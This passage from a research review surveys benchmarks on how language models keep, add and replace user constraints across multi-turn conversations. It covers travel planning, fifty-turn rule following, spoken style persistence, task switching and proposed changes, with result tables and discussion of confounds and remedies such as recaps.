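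| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.5% | 91.2% | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 29.3% | 83.7% | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-32B | 17.9% | 80.1% | 0.80 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always found a plan that respected the constraints, but most of its plans were not good enough to do the job. Across the ten models, about 18% of tasks ended early because the model kept breaking constraints it had already been given. Preferences were harder for the models than facts about the home, possibly because one preference can rule out many tools. A missing iron removes one option, while a dislike of heat also removes the hair dryer and the steamer.

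To test whether models broke constraints because they forgot them, Liu and colleagues added a constraint-tracking module, which adds a list of every constraint revealed so far to the model's input at each turn. The valid plan rate rose by roughly 5–15%, but accuracy rose by less than 3% for three of the four models tested. Forgetting therefore explains some of the broken constraints, but a model with the full list still has trouble producing a plan that works.

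More worryingly, when models fixed the newest complaint about a plan's quality, they broke constraints they had previously satisfied. Liu and colleagues told models which of the four quality standards their plans had failed and gave them up to six more turns. Accuracy improved by around 10%, but the valid plan rate dropped by roughly 40% for two open models and 20% for two proprietary ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models are biased towards recent information, which would also fit the overspent travel budgets.

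They also found that plans got worse as a conversation went on, and attributed this to the growing number of constraints. As with Laban and colleagues' early answers, part of the decline may be an artefact, because conversations that succeed stop early and leave mostly the harder tasks in the later turns. The main experiments have no single-turn control, so they can't separate the difficulty of learning constraints gradually from the difficulty of having 40 of them.

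### Meeting new requests while keeping old commitments

In *Trip+*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) score separately whether a model follows a new request and whether its plan still meets the earlier ones. A single score for the whole plan would not show which of these failed. The 153 conversations contain 570 user messages about trips to 40 Chinese cities. After each message, the researchers update a hidden list of the active requirements.

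Request fulfilment is the share of newly added or changed requirements that the next plan satisfies. Intent preservation is the share of older, still-active requirements that the same plan satisfies.

In one conversation, a couple wants to fly from Beijing to Shenzhen for four days. They want one room in the city's highest-rated hotel, a meal near a certain museum and a total cost of 5,400 to 7,200 yuan. In their next message, they ask to add a botanical garden on day three and keep everything else the same. The new plan must still meet six firm requirements: the dates, the return flights, the number of rooms, the hotel's rating, the meal's location and the budget. A plan that adds the garden but moves the couple to a lower-rated hotel would score 1 for fulfilment and 5 ÷ 6, or 0.83, for preservation of these six.

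| Model | Request fulfilment | Intent preservation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.46 | 0.25 |

The best models met old and new constraints about equally well, while several weaker models missed far more of the old constraints than the new ones. The models' instructions already said that earlier constraints stay active until the user cancels, replaces or relaxes them, so a general reminder of this kind is not enough to prevent this.

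Some of the low scores have little to do with memory. At each turn in Trip+, a model must decide whether to plan, ask a question or report that no plan is possible, and a wrong choice seems to lower both its fulfilment and preservation scores. Qwen3.5-122B chose correctly in only 34% of turns and scored 0.20 for fulfilment and 0.10 for preservation, but the plans it produced when planning was the right choice met 72% of the firm requirements.

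Chen and colleagues looked more closely at Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the traveller's needs changed step by step, the model did well up to the third turn, but at the fourth, fulfilment fell and preservation was down to 0.71. When bad weather or a closure forced a change, it identified the right kind of reply in 90% of cases, but fulfilment was only 0.60. Fulfilment was lowest, at 0.41, in the longest conversations, at a turn that added an ambiguous request to earlier changes.

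Trip+ has no single-turn control either, so the drop at the fourth turn may partly reflect a harder trip. The user's messages are synthetic, and no conversation goes beyond five turns, whereas other researchers have let style rules accumulate over fifty.

A plan can also meet every active requirement and still discard much of what the user had agreed to. If the couple has accepted one hotel, another with the same top rating also meets the requirement, but they may not want to switch. *Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of an accepted itinerary was kept when a flight, hotel or attraction became unavailable and the user's request stayed the same. It compared three methods, two of which used Gemini 3.8 Flash.

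| Method | Repaired, one disruption | Kept | Repaired, several at once | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan the trip again: the model reads the request and a solver finds a new itinerary | 96.0% | 65% | 93.0% | 57% |
| Repair the affected part with a planning program, without a language model | 95.7% | 93% | 89.0% | 87% |
| Have the model edit the existing itinerary | 83.7% | 93% | 67.0% | 86% |

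*"Repaired" is the share of solvable cases that ended with a valid itinerary. "Kept" is the share of the original arrangements that survived in those itineraries.*

After a single disruption, replanning changed between six and seven arrangements on average, while the other methods changed one. The solver was not told to stay close to the old itinerary, so Yuan and colleagues' results don't show that a new plan has to differ this much. But if a user doesn't mention that a hotel is already paid for, a new plan made this way could drop it.

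## Adding and replacing rules over fifty turns

A standing rule, such as a demand for two-paragraph answers, applies to every later answer, whatever the user asks about, whereas a correct travel plan needs no more work until the next change. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models follow such rules over fifty turns, and whether it matters if the user gives the rules all at once, adds them gradually or replaces them.

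### The conversations and their rules

The rules come from real chats. Canaverde and colleagues had a model extract them from a public collection of a million conversations, which people held in 2023 on two websites for trying out chatbots. They kept rules about language, style, format and length, and used three judge models to filter them:

- A rule had to suit at least 70 of 100 random tasks, which excludes a demand for a Python function.
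- At least 70% of answers written without the rule had to break it, which excludes "Answer in proper English."
- The judges had to agree in at least 70% of cases on whether an answer obeyed the rule, which excludes "Write a creative response."

The last filter is fairly loose, since the 1,446 remaining rules include "Make the answer absurd and hilarious" and an instruction to talk like a particular video-game character. Someone wrote each of these rules, but few people would want them followed for fifty turns.

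Each of the 200 simulated users asks a series of 50 questions about their day. No question depends on an earlier answer, and the user never reacts when the model breaks a rule. Canaverde and colleagues ran the same 200 series under five regimes, two of them at two different intervals, which makes seven versions of each series and 1,400 conversations in total.

| Regime | Rules in force |
|---|---|
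| One rule | One rule from the first turn to the last |
| Three at once | Three rules from the first turn to the last |
| Added | One rule at first, with a second and a third following at intervals of five or ten turns |
| Replaced | One rule at a time, with a new one every five or ten turns |
| Mixture | Up to three new rules after every one to five turns, which either join the old ones or replace them |

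When the user adds a rule, they say that the earlier ones still apply, and when they replace one, they tell the model to forget everything before it. The model therefore never has to work out whether a new rule cancels an old one, as it often would with a real user.

### How the scoring works

An answer succeeds only if it satisfies every active rule. Per-turn accuracy is the share of conversations in which the answer at a given turn succeeds. Suppose a user asks for two-paragraph answers at turn 1, emoticons at turn 11 and a poetic ending at turn 21. If the answer at turn 30 has two paragraphs and emoticons but no poetic ending, it fails, although its persistence is two-thirds.

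The judge is GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, which checks one answer against one rule at a time. To measure its errors, Canaverde and colleagues had two other models write answers meant to follow or break a rule. The judge was wrong about 6.1% of them. It tended to be too strict, rejecting 11.5% of the answers meant to follow the rule and accepting 0.7% of those meant to break it. Some of those rejections may have been correct, because the team checked only a subset of the answers by hand.

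These errors matter more when there are more rules. If the judge accepts 88.3% of answers that follow a rule and its errors are independent, an answer that follows three rules will pass only 69% of the time (0.883³). This would exaggerate the difference between one rule and three. It can't easily explain a decline during the conversation, though, because the judge never reads the earlier turns.

*ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) graded the same answers with three judge models. The choice of judge shifted a model's score by about seven points on average but hardly changed the ranking of the models.

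### How far accuracy fell

Canaverde and colleagues tested ten open models and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a lightweight proprietary model from Google that did best overall. They didn't test any company's flagship model.

| Model | One rule | Three at once | Replaced every ten turns | Added every ten turns | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 10.5 | 24.4 | 11.5 | 40.0 | 9.0 |
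| Qwen3-235B | 16.0 | 33.0 | 7.5 | 50.0 | 13.0 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 4.5 | 16.5 | 9.3 | 40.5 | 16.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 30.0 | 44.5 | 18.0 | 72.0 | 22.0 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 35.5 | 41.5 | 45.5 | 59.5 | 41.0 |
| Gemma3-4B | 54.5 | 62.0 | 44.5 | 93.5 | 48.0 |
| Average of all eleven | 26.1 | 37.5 | 22.7 | 65.4 | 27.2 |

*Fall in per-turn accuracy from turn 1 to turn 50, in percentage points.*

When rules were added, scores fell by an average of 63 points across both intervals. The score of Gemma3-4B, the smallest Gemma model in the test, fell by 93.5 points when rules were added every ten turns, so it must have started near 100% and ended near zero.

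A small drop doesn't necessarily mean high accuracy, because a model that starts low has less room to fall. GLM-4.7-Flash dropped less than Gemini with one rule and with three at once, but only Gemini and Qwen3-235B stayed above 70% throughout the mixture.

Some models may have broken a rule because they no longer received the message stating it, but this can't be the main explanation. With one rule, conversations with GPT-oss-120B averaged about 95,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), and some conversations grew too long for some models. The software then dropped the oldest messages, which could include the one with the rule. In the mixture, however, the user had stated every active rule within the previous 15 turns, and accuracy still fell by 27 points. Gemini's accuracy also fell, even though it accepts more than a million tokens and its conversations averaged at most 34,000.

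### Separating gradual addition from the number of rules

The 63-point fall for added rules can't be compared directly with the 38-point fall for three rules at once. When rules are added, the conversation starts with one active rule and ends with three, so the last turn is a harder test than the first. Suppose a model follows each rule in 90% of its answers, independently of the others, and never gets worse during the conversation. Its accuracy would still fall by 17 points as rules were added, from 90% with one rule to 81% with two and 73% with three.

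Xu and colleagues found this pattern in conversations of four to ten user turns, using format constraints that a program can check. Across 14 models, 33.4% of answers to tasks with a single constraint satisfied it. With two constraints, 20.5% of answers satisfied both, and with three, 12.5% satisfied them all. The share of individual constraints satisfied stayed between 33% and 40%, so an extra constraint didn't make the others noticeably harder to follow.

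In SEQUOR, a fair comparison between adding rules gradually and giving three at once therefore has to begin when both regimes have three active rules. This is turn 11 when a rule is added every five turns, and turn 21 when one is added every ten. Each gradual version became the lowest-scoring of all the regimes at that turn, so gradual addition scored below three rules at once even with the same number of rules.

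The age of the rules can't explain this, because the added rules were newer. At turn 30, a model given all three rules at the start has had them for 29 turns. When the rules arrive ten turns apart, the second is 19 turns old and the third only nine. Canaverde and colleagues suggest that models have trouble remembering the earlier rules or combining them with the new one, but they didn't test either explanation. Per-turn accuracy also doesn't show which rule an answer broke, so we can't tell whether accuracy falls most for the oldest rule, as it did for the budget in the travel plans when other constraints followed it.

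The model's own answers may be part of the problem. When the third rule arrives at turn 21, the history already contains twenty answers written without it, and the model may continue in the same way, whereas when all three rules arrive at the start, the earlier answers at least tried to follow them all. This would also fit the ten-turn version doing worse than the five-turn version, in which only ten such answers come before the third rule. A direct test would be to delete the old answers, as Zheng and colleagues did with split tasks.

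Xu and colleagues found no such loss over time. In their conversations, models followed constraints from the opening message as often as those stated just before the final answer, and they did no worse in longer conversations than in short ones. Ten turns may be too few for a decline to appear. The method may also have prevented one, because GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 had written the earlier replies and the tested model wrote only the last. The tested model's own mistakes therefore could not lead to further ones, whereas in SEQUOR they could do so for forty-nine turns.

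Varshney and Yadav did see a decline in short conversations when the model continued from its own replies. The persistence of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.89 at the first turn to 0.65 at the eighth, even though no more than three constraints were ever active. Persistence counts each constraint separately, so this drop isn't just a result of requiring the model to meet all of them at once. Newer and larger models may keep following constraints for longer.

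Reasoning before the answer helps models satisfy several constraints at once. In Xu and colleagues' test, reasoning raised the pass rate of Qwen3.5 27B from 22.3% to 37.6%, though answers became several times longer. Even the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, satisfied every constraint in only 48.4% of the tasks.

### What happens when a new rule replaces the old one

When the user replaced the rule every ten turns, accuracy rose back to about its first-turn level at each replacement (turns 11, 21, 31 and 41). The length of the conversation alone therefore doesn't seem to stop models from following a rule they have just received.

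The recovery didn't last, and accuracy often fell faster after a replacement than it had after the first turn. Although the last replacement came at turn 41, only nine turns before the end, accuracy at turn 50 was 22.7 points below its first-turn level. That is nearly as much as the 26.1 points models lost over 49 turns with a single unchanged rule. Gemini fell by 11.5 points with replacements and 10.5 points without them.

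Canaverde and colleagues don't explain the faster decline. One possibility is that the history contains answers in several abandoned styles, which remain there even after an instruction to forget the old rules. The score would not show whether the model had returned to an old style, because it measures only compliance with the active rules.

These results suggest that an explicit reset could help a user whose requirements have built up. The user could list the rules that still apply and tell the model to disregard all earlier ones, instead of adding a fourth instruction to three old ones. SEQUOR doesn't test this remedy on its own, though. A replacement cancels the old rule, reduces the number of active rules to one and puts that rule in the newest message. Any of these changes could cause the jump. To separate their effects, researchers would have to repeat an unchanged rule every ten turns,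 or restate all three rules whenever the user adds one.

The mixture includes resets that introduce several rules. Canaverde and colleagues saw small improvements after resets in the mixture, but accuracy still declined over the whole conversation. A user who relies on resets would probably have to repeat them.

### New speaking styles that models adopt and then lose

Models that converse by voice can also take up a change and then lose it, sometimes within two turns. In *Style Amnesia*, Lin, Chiang and Lee (2025) told such models to speak with a certain emotion, accent, volume or speed for the rest of the conversation. A simulated user then held a four-turn conversation with each model on each of 100 everyday topics. In one test, the user asked for an angry voice and then, at the second turn, for a sad one. In another, the user changed the requested accent from North American to Indian.

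| Model and style | First reply in the style | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, sad after a switch from angry | 82% | 55% | 40% |
| GPT-4o, sad from the start | 78% | 65% | 44% |
| Gemini Live, sad after a switch from angry | 66% | 61% | 64% |
| Gemini Live, sad from the start | 72% | 54% | 47% |
| GPT-4o, Indian accent after a switch | 100% | 99% | 93% |
| Gemini Live, Indian accent after a switch | 99% | 95% | 91% |

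*Share of replies in the requested style.*

GPT-4o switched to a sad voice immediately, but two turns later only 40% of its replies still sounded sad. The switch doesn't seem to be the cause, because the sad voice faded about as much when the user had asked for it from the start. Gemini Live was less likely to sound sad at first, but that likelihood stayed about the same over later turns. Oddly, it kept the sad voice better after a switch than without one.

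The angry voice disappeared immediately, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because both models had sounded angry in only about a third of their first replies. The accent test is clearer, since both models went from using a North American accent in nearly every reply to using it in none. By the last turn, that accent had returned in 7% of GPT-4o's replies and 9% of Gemini Live's. This could be a relapse, or just a drift back to the accent that both models use by default.

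An average over the three replies would not distinguish a slow start from a change that fails to last. GPT-4o's sad voice averaged 59%. A model that scored 40%, 55% and 82% would have the same average, but its user would only need to wait, while GPT-4o's user would need to repeat the request. Recovery time, the number of turns before a model responds to a change, doesn't capture the later decline either, because GPT-4o responds immediately here. SEQUOR's replacements show the same pattern of an immediate response followed by a decline.

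Adding a style also caused trouble for GPT-4o. When the user asked for an Indian accent at the first turn and slow speech at the second, GPT-4o did both in 88% of replies at first and 59% two turns later. It used the accent in 70% of its fourth replies, compared with 97% when the user asked only for the accent. Gemini Live still did both in 99% of replies.

A classifier judged the emotions and accents. It agreed with human listeners only moderately on emotions but much more closely on accents. Both models are also previews from 2025, but newer voice models still have trouble with instructions from earlier turns. In *Do Multi-Turn Conversational Capabilities Carry Over from Text to Speech?* (2026), the best of six models, Qwen3.8 Omni, met every criterion in 60.2% of spoken conversations, though that test measures the content of the replies, not the voice.

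Lin and colleagues also tested whether the models had forgotten the style. In conversations without a switch, they asked the model before each later reply which style the user had requested. GPT-4o answered correctly every time, even though its sad voice was fading. Answering the question also helped the models keep the style. For the sad voice, GPT-4o's later replies scored on average 26.7 points below its first reply without the question and 14.9 points below with it. For the smaller GPT-4o mini, the gap shrank from 65.3 to 30.3 points.

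Such a reminder seems to work only when it is correct. Step-Audio 2 mini, an open model, recalled the sad style correctly 85% of the time at the second turn and 55% at the fourth, and its gap shrank by only three points. Varshney and Yadav had Llama-3.1-8B write out the current rules before each answer, a harder task because the rules kept changing. Its lists were completely correct only 0.3% of the time, and persistence fell from 0.79 to 0.59. When they gave it a correct list of the active rules instead, persistence rose from 0.80 to 0.88 in a similar set of conversations.

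## Revising a request and switching to another task

In SEQUOR, the user explicitly tells the model to forget the old rule. People usually revise a request less explicitly, writing something like "How about Brooklyn?" and leaving the model to work out which earlier details still apply. Tack and colleagues tested how well models do this on problems with known answers.

### Building a conversation from its end

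They describe a request as a task plus its arguments, which are the details needed to carry it out, such as the city and the diet in a restaurant search. The user can revise an argument, switch to another task, or add an argument not mentioned before (a "reveal").

Suppose the conversation ends with the test question, a request to book a table at a vegan restaurant in Brooklyn. GPT-5.1 extracts the task and its arguments, then invents an earlier value for one argument (New York) and an earlier task that could lead to the booking (looking for a restaurant). A program orders these pieces so that the old value comes before its correction and the user finishes describing one task before moving to the next.

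| Turn | What the user does | Change | Task | Arguments that now hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks for a good restaurant in New York | Opening request | Find a restaurant | New York |
| 2 | Mentions being vegan | Reveal | Find a restaurant | New York; vegan |
| 3 | Asks about Brooklyn instead | Revision | Find a restaurant | Brooklyn; vegan |
| 4 | Asks for a table | Switch | Book a table | Brooklyn; vegan |

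By turn 4 the user wants exactly what the test question asked for, and only the reply to that turn counts towards the score. The last message mentions neither Brooklyn nor the diet, and the model has to find both in the history. (The team's own rules for search questions would reject this pair of places, because a revised value has to contradict the old one and Brooklyn is part of New York.)

After a switch, the history also contains facts that matter only to the earlier task. To check whether these facts affect the answer, the team gives GPT-5.1 all the information in one message and has it answer the final question with and without them. The team keeps the earlier task only if the two answers agree or the answer with the extra facts is correct. If GPT-5.1 later fails in the conversation, the extra facts alone are unlikely to be the reason.

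### Scores after six changes

Tack and colleagues took problems from four existing benchmarks: 200 maths problems from GSM8K, 100 questions from BIRD-SQL that a model must turn into database queries, 100 research questions from BrowseComp+ that each contain several clues, and 50 software issues from SWE-Bench Verified that an agent must fix in real Python projects. In the main test, every conversation contains two reveals, two revisions and two switches.

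| Model | GSM8K | BIRD-SQL | BrowseComp+ | SWE-Bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.0 → 80.5 | 80 → 71 | 65 → 57 | 86 → 80 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.0 → 83.0 | 77 → 61 | 53 → 50 | 80 → 62 |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.0 → 82.0 | 72 → 66 | 49 → 34 | 72 → 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0 → 82.0 | 75 → 72 | 51 → 40 | 86 → 84 |
| Grok 4.20 | 97.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 67 | 50 → 33 | 84 → 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 68 | 55 → 52 | 86 → 72 |
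| Kimi K2.5 | 97.0 → 75.5 | 72 → 66 | 44 → 30 | 82 → 70 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5 → 78.5 | 76 → 53 | 36 → 15 | 76 → 76 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 95.5 → 73.5 | 61 → 56 | 17 → 5 | 56 → 0 |

*Percentage correct with the whole request in one message, then after six changes.*

Scores fell in 35 of the 36 pairings of model and benchmark and did not change in the other. On GSM8K, every model solved at least 95% of the problems in one message and then lost 16 to 22 points. Losses on the other benchmarks vary much more.

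The three zeros on SWE-Bench Verified are weak evidence that those agents misunderstood the user. Each agent could make 100 tool calls per turn, and several, including GPT-5.1, ran out before finishing. Fewer than 4 of the 100 calls in a turn went to running or editing code, and the rest went to searching and reading files. GPT-5.1 scored 50% with reveals alone and 62% with revisions alone, but zero whenever a conversation included a switch. Tack and colleagues raised the limit to 200 calls for Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V3.2, which reached the limit more often, so DeepSeek's unchanged 76% isn't directly comparable with the zeros.

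Six changes in seven turns is also more than most users would make. The coding sessions Baumann and colleagues studied averaged about 13 prompts, and "mind changers" were rare.

### Which kind of change costs the most

Tack and colleagues also tested the changes separately.

| Changes in the conversation | GSM8K | BIRD-SQL | BrowseComp+ | SWE-Bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one message) | 99.0 | 80 | 65 | 86 |
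| Two reveals | 96.0 | 76 | 46 | 80 |
| Two revisions | 97.0 | 77 | 61 | 90 |
| Two switches | 87.5 | 65 | 62 | 82 |
| Two revisions and two switches | 84.5 | 68 | 54 | 80 |
| All six | 80.5 | 71 | 57 | 80 |

*GPT-5.5, percentage correct.*

On GSM8K, most of GPT-5.5's loss comes from switching. Its separate losses from reveals, revisions and switches add up to 16.5 points, only slightly less than the 18.5 points it loses when all six changes are combined.

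Tack and colleagues conclude that switching is consistently the hardest change. For GPT-5.5 this holds on maths and database queries but not on the other two benchmarks, where reveals lowered scores more. On BrowseComp+, two reveals lowered its score by 19 points and all six changes by only 8, which is hard to explain if each change simply makes the conversation harder. The coding benchmark has only 50 tasks, so its scores are too coarse for fine distinctions. GPT-5.5 scored 90% with revisions and 86% without any changes, a difference of two tasks.

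Revealing details over several turns caused only a small loss on GSM8K, which is surprising because Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 lost about 25 points on maths when the problems came in pieces. Some of the difference may arise because Tack and colleagues spread the details over three turns, whereas the snowball problem took five.

Longer conversations might lower scores even if nothing changed. To check this, Tack and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 on GSM8K conversations. It scored 87.0% on four-turn conversations with one change of each kind, and 87.5% when they repeated three of the user's messages to make seven turns. With seven turns and six changes, it scored 82.0%. In this test, the extra changes lowered the score by about five points, and the extra turns did not lower it.

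Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, ran a stricter version of this control and got a different result for maths. In their test, users replace some requirements and withdraw others before asking for a final answer. In the control, the user states the final request in the first message and confirms in each later turn that nothing has changed. Over 125 tasks, Qwen3.5-122B averaged 0.778 out of 1 when it got the request in a single message, 0.734 in the control and 0.469 when the request changed. But on the 21 tasks that were GSM8K problems, it got 20 right with a single message and 14 in both kinds of conversation. The team attributes this drop to the model committing to an answer too early. The sample is small, but the result means that some of the loss on maths may have nothing to do with changed requests.

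Results for newer models are also mixed. *DynaRev* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five web agents on 181 tasks in which the user adds or replaces requirements while the agent is browsing. On tasks that mainly involve navigating websites, all five satisfied a smaller share of the requirements when the user replaced one than when the user only added some. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.70 with replacements and 0.86 with additions, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.64 and 0.79. On long research tasks, however, all five did better with replacements. The tasks with replacements are different from those with additions, so something other than the type of change may explain these differences.

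### Whether models can say what the user wants

A wrong final answer doesn't show whether the model lost track of the request or understood it and then failed to carry it out. To check whether GPT-5.1 had lost track, Tack and colleagues asked it at the end of each turn to state what the user currently wanted. A judge model then compared this statement with the true request.

| Kind of change (GSM8K) | Correct after one | Correct after two |
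|---|---|---|
| Reveal | 99% | 98% |
| Revision | 98% | 96% |
| Switch | 89% | 82% |

GPT-5.1 hardly ever lost track of a revised value, but it misstated the request in nearly a fifth of cases after two switches. Its final answers follow the same order, with 97.0% correct after two reveals, 96.5% after two revisions and 87.0% after two switches. So misunderstanding the request probably causes much of the loss from switching on GSM8K. But after two switches, GPT-5.1 answered correctly more often than it correctly stated what the user wanted. The judge may have been strict, or the model may have left out a detail when stating the request but used it when calculating.

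Models handled a switch better when it came last. Tack and colleagues compared GSM8K conversations that ended on a switch with conversations in which a reveal or a revision followed it. The four models tested did substantially worse in the second group, although all the conversations contained six changes and the underlying problems were about equally hard. In the restaurant example, a user might switch to asking for a table and then move the booking to eight o'clock. The model would have to combine the new time with a place and a diet that the user mentioned during the previous task.

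### Changes of mind in restaurant reservations

*Quantifying Conversational Reliability of Large Language Models under Multi-Turn Interaction* (Myung, 2026) tests tracking almost in isolation. The model reads a conversation about a restaurant reservation and reports the final date, time and number of people. GPT-5 wrote about 100 of these conversations, along with single messages that contain a complete reservation. The conversations contain only the user's messages, so the model has no earlier replies that could affect its answer.

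Nine models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, got all three values right for 92–100% of the single messages and 79–89% of the conversations.

| What complicates the conversation | Date | Time | People | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user changes their mind | 91% | 96% | 99% | 85% |
| Small talk comes in between | 91% | 97% | 97% | 86% |
| The user mentions other people's reservations | 94% | 98% | 99% | 91% |

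*Share of correct values.*

Scores were lowest for changes of mind, but only one point lower than for small talk. The rows overlap because GPT-5 often combined complications in one conversation. In every row, the models got the date wrong more often than the other values. These models are older than GPT-5.1, and Myung requires all three values to be exactly right, so the 85% is roughly consistent with the 96% that GPT-5.1 reached after two revisions.

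Some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the answer key. In a published example, the user asks for a table at 7 pm, mentions that a friend booked for 6 pm, and raises the number of people to four. The model answers 7 pm, which looks right, but the key lists 6 pm. It is also uncertain how far scores drop from single messages to conversations. The nine models' conversation scores average about 86%, but Myung's significance test uses 92.4%. Both sources give 98.1% for single messages.

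Myung also tested switching directly. The user moves between subjects such as the weather and share prices, and the model has to pick the right tool for the last message. GPT-4o chose correctly in 99% of conversations and Qwen3-32B in 47%, although both scored 100% when given the last message alone. In one failure, the model used the stock tool again for a question about the weather in Paris. GPT-4o did worse at keeping to a sentence limit. When the first message asked for at most five sentences and the last invited a long answer, it kept to the limit 63% of the time, down from 96% when both requests were in one message.

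### Dropping what no longer matters

Older models had trouble even with a switch to an unrelated task, which should be easier because the model can ignore everything before it. Gupta, Sheth and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Task Interference*, put six correctly answered examples of one task into the history and then asked a question from another. After six news summaries, GPT-4's accuracy on algebra questions fell by about 8% relative to its score without a history, and Mistral-7B's, a small open model, fell by 23%. After six film reviews instead, Mistral-7B's accuracy rose by 12%. When the new task was to judge film reviews, GPT-4's accuracy changed by about 1% at most. The history can therefore interfere even when it contains no mistakes, but the size of the effect depends on the tasks and the model.

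A model can notice a switch and still treat the old material as relevant. In *Beyond Continuity*, Sinha, Steck and colleagues (2026) joined unrelated conversations together and asked ten models at each turn whether the user had changed the subject and which earlier turns were still relevant. Because the joined conversations were unrelated, no earlier turn was relevant right after a change of subject. In casual chats, GPT-4o-mini detected most of the changes but listed earlier turns as relevant every time, while GPT-4o listed them in about 4% of cases. Most models were worse at detecting changes later in a conversation, and a phrase announcing the new subject helped. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and Sinha and colleagues scored only what the models listed as relevant, not whether it affected their replies.

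### Restating the request

If the model fails because it loses track of the conditions, a recap should help. Tack and colleagues tried two kinds with GPT-5.5 on BIRD-SQL. In one conversation, the user has been asking for a list of bank customers and then writes, "Hold on, instead of listing them, I want the count." A prompt recap adds a sentence asking the model to list all the conditions that still apply before it answers. An oracle recap gives the model the correct list, which the researchers know because they constructed the request. In this case, the conditions are that the customers are women, were born before 1950, and are in the district of Sokolov.

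Both recaps helped, and the oracle recap helped more. After two switches, the oracle recap raised GPT-5.5's score from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% when the question came in a single message. No combination of changes brought the score back to 80%.

With the oracle recap, GPT-5.5 no longer has to work out what the user wants, so the remaining five points can't come from losing track of the request. They amount to five questions, so chance may account for some of them, but the old queries in the history could also still be affecting the new one. The ten points gained are harder to interpret. GPT-5.5 may have misunderstood the request in those conversations, or it may have understood it and still benefited from seeing it again just before answering. In Lin and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o kept its sad voice better when asked to name the style, even though it had never forgotten the style.

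Zhang, Cao and colleagues found that giving Qwen3.5-122B the true final request raised its average score from 0.367 to 0.549, still well short of the 0.778 it reached with a single message. This recovered less than half of the loss, compared with two-thirds for GPT-5.5. The team also built a tracker that updates a list of active requirements after each message, which raised the average to 0.467. In a later run, the tracker scored 0.428 and a plain recap that used as many model calls scored 0.441, so the tracker had no clear advantage. Qwen's scores for changing conversations range from 0.23 to 0.47 across the team's experiments, so they can only be safely compared within the same experiment.

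Reasoning didn't help GPT-5.1, which scored 82% on GSM8K after six changes with reasoning switched on and 83% with it switched off. Training helped, at least on the same kind of conversation. Tack and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, for fewer than 50 steps on GSM8K problems with changing requests, rewarding only a correct final answer. Its score on such conversations rose from 64% to 76%, and its score on single messages rose from 94% to 95%. Whether the gain carries over to database queries or coding is unknown.

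### When the new task needs the model's earlier work

In web browsing, an agent can rewrite the request without discarding its progress. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash continue after each change with all the user's instructions merged into one up-to-date request. The share of requirements it satisfied rose from 0.647 to 0.718, and it needed about five fewer steps. Clearing the history as well reduced the share to 0.663, and also resetting the browser reduced it to 0.525, below the result with no adjustment.

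This seems to conflict with the split tasks, where deleting the model's old replies raised its scores. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) suggests that the difference depends on whether the next message relies on those replies. In a split task, the user's messages contain everything needed for the answer. But a user who says "book the second one" is referring to a list that exists only in the model's reply. On tau2-bench, where agents handle customer service with tools, tool results exist only on the agent's side of the conversation, and every model tested scored 0% once its earlier messages were deleted. Tack and colleagues' conversations don't include this problem, because the final question must be answerable from the user's messages. Deleting the replies might therefore work well on their test but fail in many real conversations where the user switches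 tasks.

*Agentic Context Management* uses a second model to write out the current request from the user's messages alone and then check the earlier replies against it. The conversation can then continue from the written request and whatever work passed the check. On hard examples of Laban and colleagues' split programming tasks, this raised GPT-5-mini's score from 15.8% to 64.4%. When the second model was also given the replies while writing out the request, scores on two of three tasks fell below those with no intervention, and telling it to ignore the replies didn't solve the problem. A prompt recap has the same weakness, since the model lists the conditions with all its old answers still in its context. On tau2-bench, the method avoided the collapse to zero, but none of its versions did better than leaving the conversation unchanged.

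## Proposed changes that the user accepts or rejects

People often suggest a change before deciding whether to make it. Someone planning a purchase might write, "What if we only got two bags?" and a message later, "No, forget that." The requirements are the same as before, but the conversation now contains a number that doesn't apply. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that a rejected proposal lowered models' accuracy more, on average, than an accepted one.

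### One task in four conversations

Their benchmark, Intent-Eval, uses 414 of the tasks that Laban and colleagues had split into pieces. For each task, the team wrote a replacement for one requirement. The replacement is a different number in the 103 maths problems, a new function name in the 100 programming tasks, a different condition or output column in the 107 database queries, and a different input to a tool in the 104 tool-call tasks. People then checked that each change was clear and fitted the rest of the task.

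In one problem, a chef buys four bags of onions. Each bag weighs 50 pounds and a pound costs $1.50, so the chef spends 4 × 50 × $1.50 = $300. The user gives these details one at a time. Right after the message about the four bags, the conversation continues in one of four ways.

| Version | The user's two extra messages | Bags that count | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No event | None | 4 | $300 |
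| Clarification | Asks how the number of bags enters the calculation, then why it matters | 4 | $300 |
| Rejected change | Proposes two bags, then tells the model to ignore the revision | 4 | $300 |
| Accepted change | Proposes two bags, then confirms the change | 2 | $150 |

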